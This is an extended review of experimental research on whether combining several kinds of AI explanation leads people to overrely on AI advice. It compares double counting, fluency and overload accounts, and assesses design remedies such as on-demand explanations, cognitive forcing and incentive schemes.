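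| Text | Written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Text | Sentences extracted from the passage | 67.5% |

The groups without explanations did better than those with several common types of explanation, but none of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.28 for highlighting and p = 0.33 for text), and most groups had only 15 people. It is safer to conclude that the explanations brought no clear benefit.

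Participants scored highest with the highlighting from integrated gradients, although they rated it less helpful than the words chosen by people and took longer with it. Pafla and colleagues speculate that unconvincing highlights made people read the passage more carefully. They also found that participants who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (r = −0.38). This correlation is less worrying than it sounds, because distrust improves accuracy when an AI is wrong half the time. In both of Cohen and colleagues' experiments that compared displays, people corrected the most errors with the display they gave the highest average trust ratings.

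Pafla and colleagues propose another source of false reassurance, explanation confirmation bias. People may judge an explanation by whether it highlights what they would have highlighted. The researchers noticed themselves doing this when they first looked at their own heatmaps. A doctor who already suspects melanoma because of the ragged edge will probably find a heatmap of that edge convincing. But the doctor and the model may both be responding to the same misleading feature, in which case the doctor is double counting, as Amin and colleagues describe.

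### Careful reading that still ends in error

Double counting and fluency both make people more confident. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) argue that explanations can also cause errors by changing which possibilities people think of. People can keep only a few hypotheses in mind at once, and the first ones they think of influence what they look for next. An AI's diagnosis brings one hypothesis to mind, and a supportive explanation makes it more detailed and easier to recall. People may then never seriously consider the alternatives.

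The doctor might then study the photograph for several minutes and confirm that the edge is ragged, the colour uneven and the halves mismatched. A harmless but irregular mole could have all of these features. The doctor has checked whether they fit melanoma, but not whether they fit something else just as well. A combined explanation in which every format supports melanoma could make this worse, although Pham and colleagues discuss explanations in general, not combinations.

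Unlike the short-circuiting claim, this account doesn't require people to inspect the case less, so long viewing times would not rule it out. Stable trust would not rule it out either, since Pham and colleagues predict that two people who trust an AI equally can rely on it differently because they have different alternatives in mind. They also predict that a supportive explanation will narrow people's thinking most if people see it before forming their own judgement.

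They present no new data, and most of the experiments described here are a poor test of their account. Participants in the used-car experiment chose between two answers shown on the screen, so they were unlikely to forget the alternative. The account should matter more for open-ended diagnosis, where the doctor has to come up with the right answer. To test it, researchers would need to ask people which alternatives they had considered and record whether they looked for evidence that could distinguish between them.

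### When explanations conflict

Defenders of combined explanations can reply that explanations sometimes disagree, and that a disagreement may reveal an error. The heatmaps in the chest X-ray experiment may have helped in this way, and the contradictions within some of the explanations that Kim and colleagues tested may have too.

Agreement between explanations is also worth more when they are more likely to conflict if the AI is wrong. Suppose that two explanations agree 90% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the odds that the AI is right start at 8 to 1, or 89%, agreement should multiply them by 1.5, to 12 to 1, or 92%. Conflict should divide them by 4, to 2 to 1, or 67%. The second explanation is therefore useful mostly because it sometimes conflicts with the first, which warns users that the AI may be wrong. Explanations that would agree whether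 or not the AI was right can't provide that warning, so their agreement shouldn't make users more confident.

But people may not heed the warning. Mishra and colleagues found that showing conflicting partial verdicts barely changed participants' decisions. The researchers suggest that participants may not have known what the conflict meant, since each written reason covered only the photographs or only the specifications, and none explained why the verdicts conflicted.

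But participants were right to ignore the conflict in this experiment, because conflict was no more informative than agreement. It remains to be explained why they responded to agreement but not to conflict. We also can't tell from this experiment whether they would have used conflict if it had predicted errors.

People can also overreact to disagreement. Mishra and colleagues report that *Does More Advice Help?* found that a disagreeing second opinion reduced reliance on an AI whether or not the AI was right. They also cite research showing that different explanation methods often conflict about the same output. If a heatmap and a list of scores disagree, a doctor may have found an error in the diagnosis or just a difference between the two methods.

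### Separating double counting from fluency

Double counting and fluency both predict that a second explanation will raise confidence, so comparing one explanation with two can't distinguish between them. Researchers could distinguish between them by varying what the second explanation contains. All participants would see the AI's output and one explanation. One group would see nothing else, and each of the other groups would also see one of the additions below.

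| Second explanation | If people double count | If people respond to presence and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first in another polished format | Confidence rises | Confidence rises |
| Repeats the first in clumsy wording | Confidence rises about as much | Confidence rises less |
| Polished text with no bearing on the case | Confidence does not rise | Confidence rises |

The irrelevant text, such as general facts about moles, would have to be as long as the others and not obviously out of place. If it named a different patient, people might notice and become suspicious, which would hide any effect of fluency.

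Mishra and colleagues suggest varying whether the agreeing sources are independent, how many agree, and whether their agreement predicts a correct answer. Adding a group whose second explanation comes from a separately developed model would show whether people can tell corroboration from repetition. The independent source should increase their confidence more than the repeated explanation does. If both increase it equally, people are probably counting the same evidence twice.

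The researchers should ask participants how likely the AI is to be right, once before the second explanation and once after it, because a general question about trust wouldn't show how much that explanation added to their confidence. They should also choose cases where the explanations are equally plausible whether the AI is right or wrong, so that any increase in confidence after a repeated or irrelevant explanation would be unearned. They should record how often participants go back to the original photograph, to see whether the second explanation also made them check less.

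## Overload as a rival explanation, and how to tell the two apart

A fuller display could also cause mistakes in people who are no more confident than before and who try hard to use everything on it. The family doctor might read the paragraph about the mole, match it to the heatmap, compare the four similar photographs and by then have forgotten what the original photograph showed. This cognitive overload could lower accuracy as much as short-circuiting does, but it comes from working too hard on the display rather than too little on the case.

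### The redundancy effect

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, supports combining media only when each supplies something the other lacks. A second source that repeats the first can interfere with learning. People can't tell that a passage is redundant until they have read it and compared it with what they already know, and this takes attention they need for the task. Paul Chandler and Sweller described this redundancy effect in 1991. In one of their experiments, students learned more about blood flow through the heart from a diagram alone than from the same diagram with text describing it.

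The doctor faces a similar problem when the paragraph mentions an irregular lower border and the heatmap colours the same edge. The doctor has to find the border on the heatmap and decide whether the two explanations give the same reason. If the heatmap also colours some skin beside the mole, the doctor has to work out whether that is a second reason or noise. None of this effort helps the doctor judge whether the mole is harmless.

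The redundancy effect comes from research on learning, though, whereas a doctor doesn't have to memorise the display and can ignore parts of it. What is redundant also depends on the reader, since a beginner may need text that an expert doesn't.

Repetition may burden users less than new concepts do. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to use written rules to choose foods or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. In both tasks, newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did. If this carries over to combined explanations, a counterfactual that introduces a new idea could be more demanding than a heatmap that repeats an old one. It may not carry over, though, because people can probably recognise a repeated phrase in a list of rules more easily than they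 can match a sentence to a coloured patch on a heatmap.

### Simple and complex tasks

Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI*, tested how much explanation suits tasks of different difficulty. In their first experiment, a classic visual search task, people trusted the AI more on simple tasks if it showed only its result, but more on complex tasks if it added an easily interpretable heatmap of where it had focused.

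The second experiment tested people on a more practical task, identifying things in images. *Experimental investigation of XAI design for visual task* (2024), a companion paper that appears to cover the same experiments, reports that people did better on the simple version with the AI's result alone than with multiple explanations. On the complex version, they did better with the result and an interpretable heatmap than with multiple other explanations.

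Overload could explain this pattern, because people doing an easy task gain little from an explanation but still have to process it. Short-circuiting explains it less well, because easy cases take so little effort to check that people should have kept checking them even with a fuller display. However, the work is a one-page abstract published by the Cognitive Science Society, which gives no sample sizes and doesn't report results separately for right and wrong advice. "Performance" could also include speed, so the display may have slowed people down without causing errors.

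*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of trust, 20 of them on explainability, and reports that showing multiple types of explanation at once increased cognitive load in one study and slowed users in another. This is probably not independent evidence, because the review also cites the same two studies as finding that heatmaps increased trust in complex visual tasks, and its list of affiliations includes Maehigashi's and Fukuchi's universities twice each.

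*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Herm that provides further evidence for overload. People classifying medical images reported much less mental effort and performed better with explanations of why the AI had given its output than with more information-heavy explanations of how the model worked in general or what would have changed its output. The experiment compared types of explanation, not combinations of them.

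Researchers can also interpret the same result as either overload or short-circuiting. In a 2021 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large mistakes. The team suspected information overload. Mishra and colleagues, citing the experiment, instead say that people focused on the model's reasoning rather than on the case, which is closer to short-circuiting.

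### When more explanation helps

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) expected to find overload and were surprised by how well people coped. They played 17 people up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender and gave them explanations on paper. The explanations varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the system) and completeness (how much of the system was described). The fullest version showed samples of the 100 decision trees behind each choice, a chart of the whole process and a list of 15 listeners with similar tastes.

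After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it. Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the correct and incorrect statements that person made. Most people who received moderately detailed explanations scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected these explanations to work best. People who received the fullest explanations got three of the top four scores.

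There were still signs of overload. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete had some of the worst scores. The two groups that saw the real decision trees expressed uncertainty or wanted more details 7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3 for the others. Kulesza and colleagues warn that people given the fullest explanations may concentrate on one complex part and neglect the rest.

Shorter explanations weren't necessarily easier. One group received simplified explanations that attributed each choice to a single feature, such as loudness. They found these more mentally demanding and trusted them less, perhaps because they couldn't see why loudness kept coming up.

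The study is weak evidence about how combined explanations affect decisions. Only four people received the fullest version, and the researchers tested whether people understood the recommender, not whether they could spot its errors. The questions after each song also gave people a reason to study the explanations, which a busy doctor might not have.

### What each account predicts

The three accounts make different predictions about what will happen when people see a combined explanation instead of one of its formats alone.

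| Measure | Short-circuiting | Overload | Double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Less on the case, though total time may not fall | More in total | No fixed prediction |
| Reported workload | Same or lower | Higher | About the same |
| Inspection of the case | Less | About the same, as people try to use everything | Same, or less if confidence makes checking seem unnecessary |
| Confidence | Same or higher | Same or lower | Higher |
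| Errors when the AI is wrong | More | More | More |
| Errors when the AI is right | Same or fewer | More | Same or fewer |

All three accounts predict more errors when the AI is wrong, so a fall in the correction rate can't distinguish between them. Double counting also overlaps with short-circuiting because it is one way a display could lead people to think they needn't check. But people who double count can also inspect the case as carefully as before and still reach the wrong answer.

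Errors that people make when the AI is right are more informative. An overloaded doctor could misread the evidence whether the AI was right or wrong, so both *a* (how often people follow correct advice) and *r* (how often they correct wrong advice) should fall. Under the other two accounts, people move towards the AI's answer, so *a* should rise or stay level while *r* falls.

The used-car experiment showed the second pattern. Mishra and colleagues calculate that *r* fell by 0.88 points for every point that *a* rose between the plainest and fullest displays. The ratio would be one if people had simply agreed with the AI more often on all the cars. In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, people with the combined explanation also accepted more advice, both good and bad, than people with the suggestion alone.

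Other results are also hard to explain by overload. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which overly detailed explanations from clinical systems increased trust and overreliance. In the chest X-ray experiment in *Fool Me Once?*, adding a heatmap to the written reason reduced overreliance, although overload should have made errors more likely.

### When overload leads to skimming

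Overload and short-circuiting can occur together. The doctor may read every part of the display for the first few patients, find it exhausting and then start accepting the AI's verdict after a glance. The doctor then inspects the photographs less because the display was too demanding, not because it made the decision feel easy. The annotators in Kamei and colleagues' experiment may have reacted this way, since they rated the fullest display as the most work but opened the source documents less often than they had with colours alone.

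Averages across a whole session could hide this change, so researchers should track time and inspection from case to case. If people are giving up, they should start slowly, report a high workload and then speed up. If the display reassures them from the start, they should inspect less even on the early cases, without reporting a high workload. People also speed up with practice, so researchers would need to compare the change with that in a group that saw only one format.

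In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that some participants had given up in this way. They asked people whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either photographs of similar plates or a list of ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with the photographs but only 48% with the lists. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the lists took too much thought, so people relied on the AI rather than examine them.

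The evidence for that explanation is indirect. The workload ratings came from a separate experiment in which people predicted the AI's answer. Those participants found the lists only slightly more demanding (2.94 out of 5, compared with 2.79). The paper's main conclusion is that results from such prediction tasks may not carry over to real decisions.

### Tasks that hide short-circuiting

Buçinca and colleagues call the prediction task a proxy task because researchers often use it in place of the decision they care about. People must study the explanations to predict the AI's answer, but when they make the real decision about the food, they can ignore the explanations or copy the AI.

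A proxy task can therefore reveal overload but is likely to hide short-circuiting, which depends on people being free not to look. The results of the two experiments, with 183 participants in the first and 65 who saw explanations in the second, were as follows:

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this format | 62% | 38% |
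| Judging the food: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judging the food: preferred this format | 37% | 63% |

The proxy task gave no indication that the ingredient lists would leave people worse at catching errors, and it predicted the opposite of their actual preferences. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. Participants saw the two formats separately, so the experiments can't show the effect of combining them in one display.

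Asking people to describe their thoughts can cause a similar problem. When 11 people did the real food task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people think harder about them. Researchers who use this method to check for overload could unknowingly stop people from short-circuiting. The questions Kulesza and colleagues asked after every song may have had the same effect.

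### A test with four groups

A good test of combined explanations would have four groups, all receiving the same AI outputs. One would see no explanation, one would see format A, one would see format B and one would see both. Researchers could then calculate the interaction, which is how much the effect of adding B changes when A is already present:

interaction = (both − A) − (B − neither)

The formula works for any measure, including *r*, the correction rate. These invented rates show why researchers need to look at the groups as well as the interaction:

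| Pattern | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each format does separate harm | 45% | 42% | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Combining them does extra harm | 45% | 42% | 41% | 32% | −6 points |
| Each helps, but they convey the same thing | 45% | 55% | 55% | 55% | −10 points |

In the first row, people catch fewer errors with both formats than with either one alone, but the drop is no larger than the formats' separate effects would predict. In the last row, the interaction is strongly negative, but combining the formats does no harm because the second adds nothing once people have the first. Showing that the combination itself is harmful would therefore require both a negative interaction and a lower correction rate than with either format alone.

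To separate short-circuiting from overload, researchers would also have to calculate the interaction for the other measures in the table of predictions. If combining formats reduces inspection without raising workload, short-circuiting is the better explanation. If it raises workload and also causes errors when the AI is right, overload is more likely.

Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment tested adding partial verdicts, written reasons, both or neither. The interaction in the correction rate was (35.4 − 36.3) − (40.0 − 43.8), or about +2.9 points. Together, the two additions lowered the correction rate by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

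The estimate is very imprecise. Even if every judgement were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −9 to +15 points, so combining the additions could have done considerable extra harm or none. The additions were also imperfectly crossed, because people received one written reason if they saw only the overall verdict but three if they saw all three verdicts. The fullest display therefore contained more text than the two additions would have supplied separately.

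Mishra and colleagues also measured confidence, workload and time on each page but did not report the results. These data could help show whether people found the fullest display reassuring or tiring.

The bird experiment also had four suitable groups. Adding example photographs raised overreliance by 9.5 points without highlighting and by 11.0 points with it. The interaction was therefore only 1.5 points, which suggests that the combination's high overreliance was mostly the sum of the two formats' separate effects.

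### Why the AI must often be wrong

Only the cases where the AI is wrong provide evidence about the correction rate. An experiment with thousands of decisions may therefore contain too few useful ones. Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in correction from 45% to 35%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of wrong-advice judgements needed in each group is roughly:

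n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.45 − 0.35)² ≈ 370

If each person judges 16 cases and the AI is wrong on four, the researchers need about 93 people per group. If it is wrong on only one, they need about 370. In the used-car experiment, each of the four groups made 240 judgements on cases where the AI was wrong, which would give the experiment only about a 60% chance of detecting this fall.

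The calculation assumes that the judgements are independent, but someone who accepts one wrong answer is probably more likely to accept another. A standard correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With four judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, that number rises to about 480.

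Researchers also need to test many different errors. All 960 wrong-advice judgements in the used-car experiment were about only 16 cars. If the mistakes on a few of those cars were unusually hard to spot, the results might not apply to other cars, however many people took part.

Detecting an interaction takes even more data because the calculation combines the uncertainty from four groups. Detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points would take about 750 independent judgements of wrong advice per group. Detecting one of 5 points would take about 3,000 per group, which means 3,000 people in total if each judged four wrong answers. Researchers could recruit fewer people by making the AI wrong more often, but participants might then become suspicious and check its advice more than they would with a reliable system.

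### Combining results across studies

A meta-analysis pools results from many experiments, so it can detect effects that single experiments are too small to find. Haag pooled 27 articles and found that, in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, people performed 0.09 standard deviations better with explanations than with AI advice alone. If people's accuracy varied as much as it did in the used-car experiment, this would raise accuracy by about one percentage point. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

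The type of explanation did not significantly change the effect (p = 0.49). The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the last two were imprecise, so the three types may still differ. The analysis suggests that designers can't expect to improve decisions just by choosing a particular type.

Haag interprets the result using cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the presentation of information suits the mental work a task requires. A heatmap might help someone search a cluttered image but be useless to someone who can see the answer at once. Cognitive fit could explain why the best display in Maehigashi and colleagues' experiments depended on the task's complexity, but Haag did not measure fit directly.

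The meta-analysis excluded experiments in which people predicted the AI's output, so these proxy tasks did not distort its results. But it had no separate category for combined explanations and measured only overall accuracy. To test the short-circuiting claim, a future meta-analysis would have to record how many formats people saw and pool the results for right and wrong advice separately.

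## Designs that keep people checking

Haag's meta-analysis gives little reason to expect that switching to another type of explanation will make people much better at using AI advice. Other remedies change how many explanations people see, when they see them, how much of the thinking they do themselves and what they gain by doing it. In most experiments on these remedies, people saw at most one explanation, so the results show what can keep people checking but not whether it would undo any harm from a combined explanation.

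### Leaving formats out

The simplest remedy is to show a second format only if it answers a question the first doesn't. This addresses double counting and overload, because users can't mistake a format they never see for extra evidence or spend time reading it.

The paragraph in the family doctor's display already describes the mole's ragged lower edge, so a list of scores with the border at the top would add almost nothing. The heatmap highlights the same edge, but it may be worth keeping if it shows exactly where to look. The four photographs of similar melanomas don't show how many harmless moles look just as similar. The designer could address this by replacing two of the melanomas with the closest harmless matches.

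Keeping every format and adding a warning about what each one doesn't show may not be enough, though it would be easier. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025), in which Xuan and colleagues proposed pairing explanations that correct each other, gives several reasons for doubt. An explanation omits too much for a designer to list, and a warning helps only people who understand it and can act on it. The warning may also reduce their trust in the system without teaching them anything more about the model.

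Selecting which formats to show has less direct evidence than the other remedies. The X-ray and used-car experiments suggest that an extra format helps when it gives people something to check, but neither compared a carefully chosen second format with a redundant one. Users would lose formats that many of them like, and the designer has to guess which questions users will have. A dermatologist and a family doctor probably need different answers.

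### Explanations on request

A designer can also put a format behind a button instead of removing it. This is mainly meant to reduce overload, since people read only what they ask for.

In September 2026, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) observed 24 people who could switch at any time between an interactive graph of causes and effects, a direct written explanation and a story with fictional characters. The participants knew little or nothing about causal inference. They worked through questions about tutoring, rice farming and supply chains, such as how the rice yield would change as farmers used more nitrogen.

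Everyone used the graph or its numbers to work out the basic structure, though some read one of the texts first. Twenty people said they switched formats when they were unsure of something, such as whether an arrow meant a positive or a negative effect. Fifteen said their choice depended on how well they knew the subject. When the researchers asked about an ideal display, 21 wanted one that was layered, on demand or dynamic, often with a graph or a short conclusion first. Optional text could still be a burden, as 22 people complained about problems such as length, repetition or jargon.

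People can evidently look for explanations when they need them, but the study doesn't show that this prevents errors. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group that saw everything at once. Their participants were also trying to understand models the researchers had already reviewed, not deciding whether to trust an AI that might be wrong.

Experiments with wrong advice are less encouraging. People using the loan dashboard built by He and colleagues could open whichever explanations they wanted, and they overrelied on the advice more than people who were given advice alone. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested four kinds of on-demand explanation for screening job applicants, including a hybrid that combined information about the model with statistics on its training data. Accuracy and overreliance did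 not differ significantly among the four.

### Will confident people open anything?

As the checking rule predicts, people who feel certain have little reason to press a button for help, yet their mistakes most need catching. Cau and Spano found that participants who asked for help were less confident than those who didn't. They suggest that seeking help may reduce confidence, but it is equally possible that unsure people asked more often.

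It makes sense to keep the evidence about a case in view and put only the explanations behind a button, because a confident doctor may never click it. Skipping a persuasive paragraph does little harm and may spare the doctor a misleading argument, but a doctor who never sees the original photograph loses the best chance of catching the error.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people have to click to see the evidence. They asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's fact-checks. Each claim came with two evidence documents, which people could open in boxes on the same screen. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty about it.

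Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used it less often when they also had a written explanation, as the short-circuiting claim would predict. They still turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient, so the explanation didn't completely replace checking. People may be unwilling to click even once if the link leads to another site. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with links to outside sources, in which people opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time.

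The wording of the question may also matter. In an early pre-test, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. After three sessions, they noticed that people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. To direct attention back to the AI, they changed the options to "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research" and allowed five minutes per claim. A designer who wants more checking could ask the doctor whether the mole is harmless, rather than whether to accept the AI's diagnosis. Three sessions are weak evidence that this would help, but the change is easy to try.

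Some systems show the AI's advice itself only when users ask for it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In the first, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They followed the advice more when they had asked for it, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. In another experiment, the key revealed a score for how similar the faces were. People followed the AI less when they had asked for the score than when it appeared automatically, which reduced overreliance.

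Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three experiments. But the AI was right on 92.5% of pairs, so people could catch an AI error on only 12 of the 160 pairs in the first experiment.

### Leaving part of the reasoning to the user

A partial explanation gives people some of the reasoning and leaves them to finish it. This is meant to keep them from feeling that the decision is already justified. For instance, if an AI suggests a route, the display might add up the first few distances and leave the user to add the rest.

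*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two studies of this idea. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further.

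Leaving work to the user helped, but explaining everything helped more. This suggests that fuller explanations don't always discourage checking, although the full ones here contained more reasoning, not necessarily more formats. Both tasks resemble the mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, since a user can add up a route or compare a correction with the original sentence. A complete explanation probably makes errors in such tasks easier to find.

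Partial explanations might work better than full ones when a full explanation persuades people without helping them check, as the paragraph about the mole could. The two studies can't show whether this is true. When a full explanation is easy to check, showing only part of it gives users more work and leaves them worse at catching errors.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to discourage people from following an AI by rule of thumb. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals,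 it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

The forcing designs worked as follows:

- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion and explanation appeared.

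The researchers compared these with two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and explanation at once, one of which also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Some participants worked without AI. These are the results for finding the main source of carbohydrate:

| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
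| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people were 41 points less accurate with the ordinary displays than with no AI. Forcing reduced that loss by 19 points, but total accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary displays and 67% with forcing. With forcing, people seem to have caught more of the AI's errors partly by rejecting more of its good advice.

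The benefit was also smaller on the full task, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 9%. The share that followed the AI's complete suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no basis for choosing among them.

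Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings are less clear. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust and their wish to use the system were only slightly lower, and neither difference was significant. Stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Part of this correlation may arise because people who don't notice an AI's errors have no reason to dislike it.

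It isn't certain why forcing works. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests that forcing may make the task harder, which would make an explanation more worth using. But participants rated the task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84) and without it (2.86).

In their last experiment, Kokje and colleagues had people answer first, then showed the AI's advice only if it differed from their answer. People followed this advice less than advice that appeared from the start. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice.

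If a system alerts people only when its answer differs from theirs, nothing prompts them to check again when both make the same mistake. In Spillner and colleagues' task with two possible answers, people's first answers were wrong about 35% of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, about a third of the AI's errors would pass without a prompt. The share would be higher if the same cases were hard for both.

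### Making it worthwhile to think

Incentives target the trade-off between effort and benefit directly. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that people can have good reason to follow an AI even when they would do better alone. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer if:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the person's chance of being right alone. The effort of working alone is λ, the reward for a correct answer is γ, and the penalty for a wrong one is β. Working alone is worth the effort only if P_H exceeds P_AI by more than λ/(γ + β). If γ is 6, β is 4 and λ is 1, that margin is 0.1, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone will accept the answers of an AI that is right only 70% of the time.

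A bonus θ for solving a case correctly without the AI can remove this bias. It should equal λ/P_H, or 1.25 in this example, because the person earns it only when right. A larger bonus gives people a reason to work alone even when the AI is slightly better.

Holstein and colleagues tested three bonus schemes with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the case themselves. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had solved the case themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving cases where the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was the same in each group.

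| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of answers that people simply accepted. But many people gamed the bonus on every photograph by choosing to solve the case and then repeating the AI's answer, and some said so openly. Not all matching answers were gaming, since people can honestly reach the same answer as the AI, but matching answers were much less common in the group with no bonus.

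The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker than the researchers suggest. They report a highly significant gain (t = 5.04), but it was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary t-test on a difference that small would give a t of about 0.5. The researchers weighted participants by the precision of their results, which seems to have made the estimates look far more certain than they are. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be significant with or without the weighting.

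The targeted bonus also had drawbacks. People who had it reported a higher cognitive load and completed fewer photographs than those without it. They also accepted the AI's answer less often in cases where the AI outperforms people (52.3%, compared with 73.4%).

Few doctors or loan officers earn a bonus for each correct decision, and Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that fixed salaries make their scheme hard to apply. They suggest that it would suit medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation better than most work, because organisations in these fields log individual decisions and can often see later whether each one was right.

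The formula also suggests alternatives to payment. An employer could reduce λ by setting aside time for cases where the AI is unsure and counting each as more than one case in the workload. Or it could raise γ + β by auditing a sample of decisions and telling staff which errors they caught and missed. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. Holstein and colleagues tested only payment, so it is unclear how well these methods would work with AI advice. Employers would also have to avoid rewarding disagreement for its own sake, or staff would learn to reject good advice.

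### Fitting the display to the task and the person

The best explanation format may depend on the task. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested software that turns a language model's written reasoning into a graph, with lines showing which statements support or oppose others. They gave 204 people either verbal logic puzzles or visual pattern puzzles, with the reasoning shown as either text or a graph with the same content. Participants answered each of 15 puzzles before seeing the reasoning and could then change their answer. The reasoning was wrong on five of the puzzles.

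On the verbal puzzles, people with graphs corrected 12.7 percentage points more of the errors than people with text. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, but the evidence about easy ones is limited because each person saw only one easy puzzle with wrong reasoning. On the visual puzzles, people with graphs corrected 23.3 percentage points fewer of the errors and also rejected correct reasoning more often. The researchers suggest that a graph of statements suits a logical argument, but that people with a visual puzzle have to translate the graph back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues gave much the same reason for the failure of written explanations on their visual puzzles.

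People were less satisfied with graphs on the verbal puzzles, where graphs helped, and more satisfied with them on the visual puzzles, where graphs did harm. Letting people choose their favourite format would therefore have led to worse results.

Need for cognition also seemed to matter. Wang and colleagues split participants at the median and found that graphs reduced acceptance of wrong reasoning on the verbal puzzles by 19.5 points in the high group, with no reliable change in the low group. Each comparison involved only about 50 people. Across both tasks, people with a higher need for cognition also became more likely to reject correct reasoning when they had graphs.

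In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some had seen a local explanation of which features mattered for that applicant, and others had seen a more general account of the model. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, local explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among those with a high need for cognition.

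| Study | Change to the display | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos | Cognitive forcing instead of ordinary displays | Overreliance fell from 50% to 37% (not significant) | Fell from 77% to 57% |
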